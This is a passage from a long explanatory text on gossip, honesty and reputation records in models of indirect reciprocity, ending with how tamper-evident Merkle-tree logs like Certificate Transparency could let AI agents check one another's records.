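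People can reduce these disagreements by dealing mainly with their own group. When they are strongly insular, stern judging can sustain cooperation with as many as five groups even when b/c = 2. But insularity reduces cooperation between groups, and people who avoid outsiders earn more than those who don't. Selection therefore increases insularity unless dealings with outsiders bring a larger benefit.

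Kessinger and colleagues also let people move to the group whose members earn more. If two groups use the same rule, the larger one usually absorbs the smaller, because its members share their opinions with more of the population. If the rules differ, a group using stern judging can often win even if it starts as the minority. Against an equally large group using simple standing, members of the stern-judging group think well of only 75% of the other group, whose members think well of 83% of them. With b = 3 and c = 1, members of the stern-judging group therefore earn about 0.16 more per round.

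Stern judging spreads here because individuals move, whereas in the tribal model of Pacheco and colleagues it needs conflicts between groups. It still depends on agreement within each group. When Kessinger and colleagues let members form opinions privately, stern judging performed poorly and simple standing usually won.

### What copying costs

Copying doesn't make opinions more accurate. Without copying errors, gossip leaves the average share of good opinions unchanged. Suppose one person in 100 wrongly thinks Ana is bad, and people gossip until they all agree. The mistake has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of spreading to everyone. On average one opinion is still wrong, but there is now a small risk that everyone will refuse to help Ana.

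Copied opinions also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Someone who hears the same thing from two people may be counting one observation twice. An average of 100 opinions with a correlation of 0.5 is only about as reliable as an average of two independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.17, the minimum for stern judging when b/c = 3, it is about as reliable as an average of six.

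People could agree and be more accurate if they combined their observations before settling on an opinion. Suppose three people agree about a recipient's reputation and independently judge a donor's act, each with a 10% chance of error. If everyone adopts the majority verdict, they are wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% if everyone copies one of the three. But a majority verdict requires three people to watch the act and somebody to collect their judgements.

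Listening to gossip, unlike watching on others' behalf, benefits the person who does it. Suppose a community uses stern judging with a 1% assessment error, b = 3 and c = 1, and consulting a single source produces a correlation of 0.5. Someone who never consults the source disagrees with others more often, so the share of people who think well of him falls from 91% to 83%. He loses about 0.24 per round, so listening is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

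## When second-hand information can be believed

So far, everyone who gossips has said what they believe. But suppose Cleo tells Dan about Ana, and nothing Dan then does affects Cleo. She earns the same whether she tells the truth or lies, and any cost of talking is enough to keep her quiet, as in Suzuki and Kimura's model. Even if talking were free, she would have no reason to prefer the truth.

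Volunteers who carried recording devices spent an average of 52 minutes a day talking about people who weren't there (Stanford University, 2024). Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, argue that language could only have evolved if people were mostly honest, because lying is so easy. Speakers must therefore have had some reason to be honest, such as shared interests or the risk of punishment.

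### A stake in the listener or the target

Cleo may care what happens to Dan or Ana because one of them is a relative, a friend or a rival. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, write the speaker's payoff as

V<sub>L</sub> × (listener's payoff) + V<sub>T</sub> × (target's payoff),

where V<sub>L</sub> and V<sub>T</sub> are the speaker's stakes in the listener and the target. A stake is positive if the speaker gains when the other person does well and negative if the speaker loses. If both are zero, truth and lies pay the same.

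In the donation game, a listener who believes that the target is good gives the target a benefit b at a cost c to himself. Praise therefore earns the speaker V<sub>T</sub>b − V<sub>L</sub>c, where V<sub>T</sub> and V<sub>L</sub> are the speaker's stakes in the target and the listener, and criticism earns nothing. The speaker does better by being honest about a good target if V<sub>T</sub>b > V<sub>L</sub>c, and about a bad target if V<sub>T</sub>b < V<sub>L</sub>c. Because these conditions are opposite, a speaker with given stakes will either always praise the target or always criticise him, and the listener learns how the speaker feels about the target but nothing about how the target behaves. For example, if b = 3 and c = 1, a speaker who cares equally about the listener and the target always praises the target.

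The listener in Wu and colleagues' study plays only once and has no reputation to protect. A listener with a reputation gains from knowing the truth. Suppose that simple standing applies and almost everyone is a good discriminator. A listener who helps a bad target then wastes 1 unit of payoff, while one who refuses to help a good target ends up about 2 units worse off. In this case, a speaker who cares only about the listener should tell the truth.

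Lying can still be worthwhile for a speaker who has a stake in the person she is describing. If she falsely praises a friend, the friend gains 3 and the listener loses 1, so the lie is worthwhile if her stake in the friend is more than a third of her stake in the listener. If she slanders a rival, the rival loses 3 and the listener loses 2, so the lie is worthwhile if her ill will towards the rival is more than two thirds as strong as her goodwill towards the listener. Self-praise is the extreme case, since nobody has a larger stake in a person than that person does.

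Wu and colleagues also analyse three other games and derive a general rule. A speaker should be honest if the truth helps everyone she wants to help and harms everyone she wants to harm, and should lie if it does the opposite. In mixed cases, the decision depends on the size of the stakes and payoffs, and speakers who misjudge these are most likely to choose wrongly when honesty and lying have almost equal payoffs. The few existing studies fit the rule. For example, people were more likely to describe a cooperative rival as a free rider, and to mislead members of another group when the truth would have helped them.

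### The value of being known to talk

A speaker may also gain because other people know that she gossips and want her to speak well of them. Xinyue Pan and colleagues modelled this in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024). CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, summarises the model. Pairs of agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Each agent either gossips or doesn't, and follows one of six rules for cooperating:

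- always cooperate;
- never cooperate;
- cooperate with partners who are expected to cooperate ("virtuous");
- cooperate only with partners who cannot easily be exploited ("exploitive");
- cooperate only with gossipers ("opportunist");
- cooperate only with people who don't gossip ("reverse opportunist").

In the simulations, agents learn about one another by playing and by listening to gossip, and they can switch to a more successful neighbour's strategy. On average over 30 simulations, 90% of agents ended up gossiping and 78% cooperated. Exploitive agents made up 57% of the population and opportunists 18%.

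Gossipers did not spread when gossip only informed people, because they helped others without gaining anything. They spread once agents could protect their reputations by cooperating with gossipers. If 18% of partners are opportunists who do this, being known as a gossiper adds an average of 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 to an agent's payoff per encounter, so gossiping is worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by less than that. Opportunists also depend on gossipers, because cooperating to protect a reputation helps them only if someone will spread it.

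The agents decided whether to gossip but not whether to lie, so the model explains gossip better than it explains honesty. Deterrence gives gossipers some reason to be honest, because nobody gains by helping a gossiper who will speak badly of him anyway. Michele Gelfand, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that being known as a gossiper helps only people with a reputation for accuracy. Her team found that cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate.

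But a gossiper can abuse this power by criticising everyone who refuses her, including those whose refusals were justified. Even an honest gossiper may mislead people, because opportunists treat her better than they treat others. She can truthfully say that an opportunist helped her, but he won't help a listener who doesn't gossip. Dana Nau, another of the researchers, acknowledges in *Can't stand gossip?* (2024) that the model's predictions still need testing on people.

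### Liars and the speaker's reputation

People can also discourage lying by treating a known liar as bad. Suppose Cleo gains g from a lie and others find out with probability d. If a bad reputation costs her b, honesty pays when

db > g.

With b = 3, a lie that gains the liar 1 is unprofitable if others discover it more than a third of the time. This has the same form as the basic condition bq > c, but exposing a lie is harder than seeing a refusal to help. If two people contradict each other, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. Two honest witnesses who each misperceive 5% of acts will contradict each other 9.5% of the time. If listeners blame people for every contradiction, honest speakers may say nothing.

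Lies also differ from the random errors in earlier sections, which occur at a fixed rate, because a profitable lie becomes more common as others imitate it. Wu and colleagues cite simulations by Szabolcs Számadó and others in which deception could threaten cooperation even if few players lied at first.

In *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, Nakamaru and Kawata (2004) simulated 39 strategies, each with a rule for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rule for starting rumours and a rule for spreading them. "Advisors" cooperated and started rumours about defectors, while "liars" defected and claimed to be cooperative. Advisors could usually resist liars even though the same two players seldom met again. Advisors failed when they rarely heard correct rumours and false ones spread quickly.

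"Conditional advisors", who spread a rumour only if they had heard it from somebody who had cooperated with them, did better and resisted liars even under these conditions. Cooperators who relied only on their own experience did not resist them. Gossip can therefore be useful even when many rumours are false, if people are careful about whom they believe.

A defector can exploit this defence by winning a few people's trust through helping them, then lying to them. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping one listener costs the defector 1, so the defector gains if the lies that listener passes on bring in more than a third of an extra act of help on average. Defectors can also praise one another. Each then has a stake in the others' reputations, and someone who asks around will hear several people vouch for each of them.

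*A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (Seki and Nakamaru, 2016) describes a game with gossip sessions between rounds. Frequent gossip favoured altruism if nobody started false rumours, but an intermediate amount favoured it most if there were liars or biased gossipers. Listeners who believed everyone usually did better than those who ignored untrustworthy speakers.

This seems to conflict with the success of the conditional advisors. One possible explanation is that conditional advisors judge a speaker by how he has treated them, which a liar cannot fake without helping them. A listener who relies on a speaker's general reputation may ignore an honest person whom somebody has slandered. Ignoring speakers also leaves the listener with less information.

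Other models give less favourable results for gossip. In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, agents tell their current partner about their previous one, and their motive determines what they say. Gossip mostly reduced cooperation compared with relying on first-hand information alone. But listeners in that model never consider whether a speaker is reliable, so they have no defence against lies. Majewski and Giardini (2025), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, object more generally that many models give people nearly perfect information or let gossip spread as if it were broadcast.

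### What people do with gossip

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) tested whether gossip could replace observation. Fourteen groups of nine students played a helping game and wrote short comments about one another. Participants cooperated more with people who had received positive comments, so gossip did transmit reputations. But it also influenced participants who could already see the record of what the person had done.

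Liars can take advantage of people who rely on gossip. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, thought that hearing several statements about the same person might make this harder, because false statements should usually be in the minority. They found that more gossip helped participants recognise cooperative people, although participants tended to doubt criticism even when several statements agreed.

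Gossip may be more effective when people can also exclude those who behave selfishly. Feinberg et al. (2014) let participants in a group game pass on information about former group members to those members' next group. Participants readily did so, and the recipients used the information to exclude selfish players. The remaining players could then contribute with less risk of exploitation. People who had been excluded later contributed about as much as everyone else. Excluding selfish players is closer to partner choice than to indirect reciprocity, since it improved the recipients' own groups.

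In 2016 Junhui Wu, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange compared gossip with punishment in a similar game. The option to gossip increased cooperation, but the option to punish did not, and it reduced earnings. Participants who had been able to gossip were also more trusting and trustworthy in a later game without gossip.

The prospect of gossip can change how people behave. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019), in *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, studied 240 people in groups of three. One person divided a resource with a second, who in some groups could then send an evaluation to the third. The third person decided whether to trust the first. Pan (2021), in *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation*, cites this experiment as evidence that people cooperate more when others may gossip about them.

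In most of these experiments, participants had little to gain by lying. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) gave 234 students a reason to lie. The students played Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. From the sixth round, they could send a happy, neutral or sad face about another player and give each other private trust scores from 0 to 100. Each player also had five rivals and earned more if his average score was higher than theirs, with each point of difference worth 20 forints under high competition and 2 under low competition.

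Players sent more negative messages about their rivals, but otherwise their messages broadly matched what the target had done. Those who could have sent a message but stayed silent lost nearly 4 points on average, so players also had a reason to speak. Cooperation rose from 39% in the first five rounds to 52% when gossip began, then fell to 30% by the end.

Samu and Takács also tested two possible remedies for dishonesty. In one version of the game, players could ask a second person about the same target. In another, the listener could send a message back to the speaker, which was meant to create a social bond.

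| | Cooperation | Average trust score | Opportunities to gossip that players used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither remedy** | 41.8% | 47.9 | 95.4% |
| **Replying to the speaker** | 40.3% | 41.8 | 90.3% |
| **Asking a second person** | 30.9% | 37.5 | 74.1% |

Neither remedy increased cooperation. Asking a second person stopped players from slandering rivals under low competition, but not under high competition. Players in this version were also more reluctant to praise people with good scores, and they often heard conflicting reports. High competition increased cooperation from 32% to 44% even though it gave players more reason to lie, apparently because they also wanted good scores themselves.

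The experiment therefore provides little support for the idea that honest gossip is enough to sustain cooperation. In every version, players who had cooperated more received more cooperation, but cooperation still declined. However, a single emoticon is a very limited form of gossip, and strangers in a laboratory cannot ask for details.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know more about the speaker. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to record up to 40 instances of gossip over ten days. About 75% of the gossip came from first-hand experience, and 74% took place between two people. Participants used cues such as a conflict between speaker and target to judge when gossip might be false, and what they heard affected how they intended to treat the target. Because the data are participants' own reports, they cannot show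 how much of the gossip was true.

In experiments on trust, Fonseca and Peters (2018) found that gossip can be useful without being perfectly accurate. Listeners still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### How many reports are worth one observation

Suppose that 90% of people are good and that somebody tells Dan that Eve is bad. The speaker misperceives 5% of acts, as Dan would himself, and one time in six she reports the opposite of what she perceived, so her reports are correct 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that Eve is bad.

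| What Dan knows | Probability that Eve is bad |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about her** | 10% |
| **One bad report** | 31% |
| **Two independent bad reports** | 64% |
| **His own observation of a bad act** | 68% |
| **Three independent bad reports** | 88% |
| **Three bad reports copied from one witness** | 31% |

After a single bad report, Eve is still more likely to be good than bad, because good people are so common that mistaken bad reports about them outnumber accurate ones about bad people. Under simple standing, if almost everyone else is a discriminator who knows what Eve is really like, Dan should refuse to help her only if the probability that she is good is below c/b, which is one third here. His own observation of her behaving badly is just enough to bring the probability below that threshold, but he would need three independent bad reports to do the same.

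In general, if a person's own observations are correct with probability a and reports with probability r, one observation is worth

ln(a/(1 − a)) / ln(r/(1 − r))

independent reports that agree. With a = 0.95, the answer is 1.3 reports if they are correct 90% of the time, 2.1 at 80% and 7.3 at 60%. Reports that are correct half of the time are worthless in any number.

If the reports conflict, Dan needs more of them. For the majority to be right about as often as his own observation, he must ask three people who are right 90% of the time, seven who are right 80% of the time, or about 65 who are right 60% of the time.

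Samu and Takács's participants gave gossip more weight than many of these figures would justify. A bad message lowered a target's trust score by 5.1 points compared with a neutral one, while a defection by the target lowered it by 9.1. A good message raised the score by 7.4 points and cooperation raised it by 8.6. One defection therefore counted as much as 1.8 bad messages, and one act of cooperation as much as 1.2 good ones. But players largely ignored criticism from people they distrusted.

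Some preference for gossip may be sensible, because three conversations about Eve may take less time than waiting to see her deal with somebody. Mitchell, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *On the reliability of unreliable information*, note that people consistently prefer learning from others to learning from experience, although information can become distorted as it passes from person to person.

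But if two of the three speakers are repeating what the third told them, Dan will be 88% sure that Eve is bad when he should be only 31% sure. A slanderer who tells three people can therefore do far more damage than one who tells only Dan. Copying helps a community agree, but it also makes it harder for listeners to check what they hear.

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites Hess and Hagen's evidence that listeners find gossip more credible when it comes from several independent sources. Even children pay attention to the number of sources, according to *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip*.

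But listeners often cannot tell where a story began. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, report that people passing on a rumour often attribute it to a knowledgeable friend of a friend and tend to leave out intermediate steps. A story that has passed through ten people can then sound as though it has passed through two, and listeners who hear it by different routes may not realise it has a single origin.

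Speakers who have never talked to one another can also give the same false report if they share a motive. For example, three of Eve's rivals may each decide to slander her. Dores Cruz and colleagues found that gossip most often passed between people who were on good terms with each other and on worse terms with the target. Dan should therefore check what he has heard about Eve with someone who saw what she did and has no quarrel with her, even if that person is outside his circle of friends.

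## What a public record has to contain

Dan could avoid most of this checking if he could look Eve up in a public record. Even if nobody can tamper with the record, its usefulness depends on what it contains. A log of acts lists whether a person helped or refused in each encounter. A log with context also includes something about the other person in the encounter, such as that person's reputation at the time or what they did. A published verdict gives only the person's reputation.

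Suppose Eve has refused to help three people who always help others, and Dan has refused to help three defectors. Their entries would be as follows.

| Type of record | Eve | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| **Log of acts** | Refused, refused, refused | Refused, refused, refused |
| **Log with context** | Refused three good people | Refused three bad people |
| **Verdict under simple standing** | Bad | Good |

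An observer with a longer log of acts could eventually tell that Dan sometimes helps and Eve never does, but not whether a particular refusal was justified. So anyone who penalises Eve for a refusal also has to penalise Dan for his.

Real rating systems differ in the same way. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) reports that eBay and Amazon Marketplace give users no information about how a trader's past partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback a person left about past partners.

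### When a log of acts is enough

Economists have studied this question mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They usually scale the payoffs so that each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l.

If the record only logs acts, defecting has the same later consequences whoever the partner was. The resulting penalty has to exceed g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, or people would cheat cooperators. It also has to be smaller than l, the gain from defecting against a defector, or people would cooperate even with defectors to protect their own records. Both conditions can hold only if g is smaller than l.

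Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, give the example of animals that mob a predator. Mobbing is much more dangerous for an animal whose companions hold back. By contrast, when two firms agree to limit production, a firm may gain more from breaking the agreement if its rival keeps to it.

In the donation game, refusing to help saves c whoever the partner is, so g and l both equal c/(b − c), or 0.5 if b = 3 and c = 1. Because no penalty can be both larger and smaller than that value, discriminators under image scoring never have a positive reason both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones.

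*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) showed that a log of acts can sustain cooperation in a large community, even though players see only what their current partner has done and not what that partner's past partners did. *Micro Theory Reading Group* (Celiktemur, 2011) sets out the conditions for two kinds of equilibrium.

In one, players cooperate only if neither has ever defected. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Every player does strictly better by following this rule if

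g/(1 + g) < δ < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2, δ must be between one third and two thirds. Less patient players would cheat, and more patient ones would cooperate with a defector to keep their own records clean. Patient players can avoid the upper limit by consulting only the acts from, say, every fourth round, which delays the consequences of each act. If g is at least as large as l, however, universal defection is the only equilibrium in which everyone has a strict reason to follow the rule.

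The other equilibrium exists for any g and l if players are patient enough. Each player cooperates with a probability that depends on the partner's record, set so that everyone is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the donation game, δ has to be at least c/b, and the record needs to contain only the partner's last act. Donors can always help someone who helped last time, and with probability 1 − c/(δb) help someone who refused. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, that probability is 63%. As players become more patient, it approaches two thirds, as under generous scoring.

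A log of acts can sustain cooperation in the donation game, but only among people who would do equally well by ignoring the log, so Takahashi's result is consistent with the failure of image scoring. *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya, 2014) shows that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past has even a tiny cost, although communication between players can restore cooperation. In an experiment reported in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021), information about partners' past play did not by itself seem to increase cooperation, and some participants appeared to defect whatever they saw.

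### Small samples and simple counts

In Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2017), players see only a random sample of their partner's past acts. A few players behave in a fixed way, whatever it earns them. If defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector (g > l), all the other players defect, however large the sample. They have most reason to defect against partners who are likely to cooperate, so a bad record doesn't reduce the cooperation a defector receives.

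If g is smaller than l, a sample of two acts is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two. If they see one, some defect and others cooperate. If nobody reacted to a single defection, players could cheat occasionally with almost no penalty. If everybody did, each defection would appear in two later samples on average and cause two more.

In Heller and Mohlin's example, g = 1 and l = 3, and the people with fixed behaviour cooperate half the time. One sixth of the other players defect after seeing a single defection. A partner with one defection in his sample defects with probability one sixth, so defecting against him gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3. But this defection appears in two later samples. One sixth of the players who see it defect in response, each causing a loss of 4, so the expected loss is 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 4/3. Because the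 gain and the loss are equal, players are willing to either cooperate or defect.

With a sample of one act, g must also be below 1. In the donation game, cooperation can again be an equilibrium, but Heller and Mohlin find that only defection is evolutionarily stable.

The record in Clark and colleagues' 2019 model is even simpler, containing only the number of times a person has defected, including defections recorded by mistake. This number never falls. Two people cooperate with each other if both their counts are below a limit K. The count includes justified defections, so refusing to cooperate with someone who has a bad record worsens one's own record.

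Clark and colleagues examine a case in which people live for five rounds on average and the system has a 2% chance of recording cooperation as defection. The model's rules imply that if one recorded defection gives someone a bad record (K = 1), only 25% of people have good records at any moment. If it takes two (K = 2), 99% do, provided that nearly everyone starts with a good record. Otherwise the share settles at 65%.

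A limit can also be too high, which lets people with low counts cheat without consequences. As lifetimes become long and errors rare, the rule can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l), and at most l/(1 + l) of the population can have good records. With l = 2.5, that is 71%. Clark and colleagues (2021) show that a log listing acts in order can support nearly full cooperation if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². Otherwise, a log of acts with occasional errors supports no cooperation that is both strict and robust to agreements between partners.

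### How much context to add

If the record also includes what the partner did in the same encounter, nearly full cooperation is possible in any Prisoner's Dilemma, including the two-sided donation game. In Clark and colleagues' equilibrium, people in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against anyone in bad standing. People in bad standing always defect. A person loses good standing by defecting against a cooperator, but not by defecting against a defector. The record doesn't need to include the partner's reputation, because his action shows whether he was in good standing.

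This works only when both people act at once. If Dan can help Eve but she can't help him at that moment, her behaviour doesn't reveal her standing, so the log has to include her reputation at the time, as simple standing requires. Cleo can then judge Dan's refusal without tracing the history of everyone Eve has met.

More context can also make cooperation harder. Heller and Mohlin compared four kinds of information about at least two of a partner's past encounters.

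| What players see | Condition for cooperation | In the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| **The partner's acts** | g < l | Possible, but not evolutionarily stable |
| **Whether both people cooperated** | g < (l + 1)/2 | b > 2c |
| **Both people's acts** | g < (l + 1)/2 | b > 2c |
| **The partner's acts towards cooperators only** | None | b > c |

When b is less than 2c, deterring cheats requires a strong response to each defection. Most people seen defecting against a cooperator are then reacting to something in the cooperator's record, and will probably cooperate with their next partner. Mutual defections more often involve people who always defect. Players therefore trust someone who took part in a mutual defection less than someone who defected against a cooperator. This penalises people who justifiably refuse to cooperate with a defector. If the record leaves out acts towards defectors,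 refusing them carries no risk.

A log of acts is also enough if people can leave a partner, provided that leaving gives both of them less than cooperating. People can then leave bad partners instead of defecting against them, and nobody gains by leaving a good one. The log only has to record leaving and defecting as different acts. It cannot do this in the donation game, because refusing to help is both the offence and the penalty.

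The context of an act is harder to record than the act itself. Clark and colleagues point out that someone who reports only on his partner has no reason to lie, because the report doesn't affect his own record. But if the partner's behaviour can excuse his own, a cheat gains by claiming that his partner defected too.

### Publishing a verdict

A published verdict can sum up all this context in a single word, as the labels in Sugden's and Kandori's schemes do. Heller and Mohlin's results imply that players cannot always reconstruct such labels from samples of past encounters, even if they see what both people did. But a reader who sees only the verdict cannot check it or apply a different assessment rule.

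In 2021 Arunas Radzvilavicius, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin examined when people would rely on an institution's judgements instead of their own. They also considered how many observers the institution needs and how many of them should have to approve before it calls someone good.

As a simplified example, suppose several observers independently judge each act, relying on the recipient's published reputation, and each observer has a 10% chance of error. Everyone follows the verdicts, and helping gives the recipient a benefit of b = 3 at a cost to the donor of c = 1.

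| Observers | Approvals needed | Called good after following the norm | Called good after breaking it | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.80 |
| **3** | 1 | 99.9% | 27% | 2.00 |
| **3** | 2 | 97% | 3% | 1.94 |
| **3** | 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 1.46 |
| **5** | 2 | Over 99.9% | 8% | 2.00 |

Breaking the norm is unprofitable if the difference between the two percentages exceeds c/b. All five arrangements meet this condition here, so the institution should choose a lenient one, which condemns fewer people by mistake. If b were only 1.3, the difference would have to exceed 77 percentage points. Requiring one approval out of three would then no longer deter defectors, but requiring two out of five still would, with hardly any mistaken condemnations.

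Once everyone else uses the institution, individuals have a reason to use it too. Suppose the institution applies stern judging and requires two approvals out of three. Someone who relies on his own observation of a single act earns 1.67 per round instead of 1.94, because he sometimes helps people the institution rates as bad or refuses people it rates as good.

Getting people to start following the institution is harder. If everyone else has independent private opinions, stern judging makes those opinions random, so the first person to follow the institution gains nothing. Each additional follower makes the institution's verdicts more useful, but followers earn more than defectors only once they make up about 35% of the population.

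### How long an offence should count

Even an accurate institution has to decide how long a bad verdict should last. Consider the two-sided donation game again, with b = 3 and c = 1. Someone caught cheating loses his good standing for M rounds, during which he neither gives nor receives help. Honest people also lose theirs by mistake with probability e per round. If everyone expects to stay for a long time, cheating is unprofitable when the probability of being caught exceeds

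e + c(1 + eM)²/((b − c)M).

At e = 1%, the results are as follows.

| Length of penalty in rounds | Honest people in bad standing | Honest person's average payoff | Chance of being caught needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 1.96 | 52% |
| **10** | 9% | 1.65 | 7% |
| **100** | 50% | 0.50 | 3% |
| **1,000** | 91% | 0.02 | 7% |

A longer penalty is useful when cheats are hard to catch, but it also excludes more honest people. Beyond 1/e rounds (100 here), lengthening it weakens deterrence, because good standing is worth little when few people have it. An offence should therefore count only as long as deterrence requires. One round is enough if the record detects more than about half of all cheats.

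A record that keeps only recent acts doesn't guarantee forgiveness. Celiktemur describes a version of Takahashi's equilibrium that needs only a limited number of past rounds. With g = 0.5, l = 2 and δ = 0.9, players can base their decision on what each of them did four rounds earlier. A player who defected four rounds ago meets defection now and defects in return, so a new defection replaces the old one on his record. He could clear his record by cooperating once, but he would lose slightly more than he would gain.

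A permanent count gives people even less reason to reform. In Clark and colleagues' 2019 model, someone whose count reaches the limit can never regain a good record, so he defects for the rest of his life. But letting cooperation improve a person's record would not raise the maximum level of cooperation.

Some of the strategies in Clark and colleagues' 2021 paper keep people from being permanently excluded too quickly. A person who is one recorded defection away from permanent exclusion cooperates even with defectors, because he has the most to lose. His record therefore worsens more slowly, and fewer people end up excluded. Clark and colleagues compare this to Elinor Ostrom's finding that cooperation lasts longer when offenders can resume cooperating before they face harsher penalties.

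Penalties can be temporary even if the log is permanent, provided its readers agree to disregard old offences. Under the leading eight norms, for instance, a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient, even though the log still shows his earlier refusal. But helping is worthwhile for him only if more than a fraction c/b of the population then accepts him as good. An institution can set a date on which a bad verdict expires, but any reader of a permanent log can hold the offence against him indefinitely.

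## Tamper-evident shared logs among AI agents

A log that keeps every offence is useful only if nobody can secretly rewrite it. Suppose Dan, Cleo and Eve each run an AI agent, and the agents check one another's records in a shared log before helping. The log's operator could show Dan that Eve's agent has refused three good recipients, then delete the refusals before Cleo looks. In a tamper-evident log the operator can still do this, but readers who compare what they saw can prove the deletion. The best-known tamper-evident log system, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Several designs from 2026 apply the same method to AI agents.

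### How the log works

The method uses two cryptographic tools. A signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Each log entry gives the time, the parties and the act, and is signed by the agent that wrote it. The signature keeps other agents from writing entries in that agent's name and the agent itself from later denying that it wrote the entry.

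The simplest way to protect a series of entries is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking that agents act within their instructions, calculates the hash of entry i as

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>),

where H is the hash function, r<sub>i</sub> is the content of the entry and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone alters the tenth of 1,000 entries, its hash changes and so does every later one. A reader who has kept the latest hash can detect this, but only by recalculating the chain.

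A Merkle tree makes checking much faster. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. The operator then signs the root and the number of entries and publishes both as a "signed tree head".

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification of Certificate Transparency, gives an example of a log with seven entries. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first two entries together and one for the last three. The reader combines these with the hash of the fourth entry, and the result should match the published root. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a finding that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for 80 million entries.

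A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. The operator supplies one hash covering the three new entries, and the reader combines it with the old root to check that the result equals the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the two would not match.

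Outside monitors download every new entry and check that the entries produce the published root. But a dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing one to Dan and the other to Cleo. Each tree would pass the monitors' checks. Dan and Cleo can discover this "split view" only by comparing tree heads. If they hold different heads for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove the deception. The proof is equally good whoever passes it on, so the listener doesn't have to trust the speaker, unlike with ordinary gossip.

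Someone still has to compare the versions of a log that different readers see. Laurie and colleagues do not define a method for this and advise readers to treat each log as a trusted third party. *Gossiping in CT*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, described three methods but expired without becoming a standard. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) considered the few existing protocols unsuitable for near-term use. Alternatively, independent witnesses can sign each tree head before readers accept it, so the operator cannot show a false version without their signatures. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts this approach for records of AI agents.

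### The experience with certificates

Certificate authorities vouch that a web address belongs to the holder of a particular key. In 2011 an intruder took over the keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of false certificates. This led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. The logs let the owner of an address find false certificates, but don't prevent them. Many browsers now reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have accepted it, so authorities have a strong reason to submit what they issue.

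Someone still has to check the logs to find a false certificate. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without the company's permission. Fina submitted them to the public logs. Cloudflare runs logs itself and operates a monitor that warns its customers about such certificates, but it learned of these only in September 2025, from outside reports.

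Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the monitor raised no alerts for this type of certificate, and that the company had too many certificates for staff to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the unauthorized certificates. It also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1, unlike browsers, don't require logging. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them.

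### What a log repairs

A shared log solves the problem of missed observations, at least for the acts it records. Cleo can look up a refusal that her agent didn't witness, and nobody can alter the entry later without risking exposure. Readers with the same copy see the same entries. If they also use the same assessment rule and starting reputations, they judge every agent the same way. This provides the advantages of public assessment without an institution that decides who is good.

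Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a signed record proves only that a participant vouched for it, not that the act took place. A false entry in a shared log misleads all readers in the same way, so it harms the agent it describes but causes no further disagreements, like a mistake that gossip has spread to everyone.

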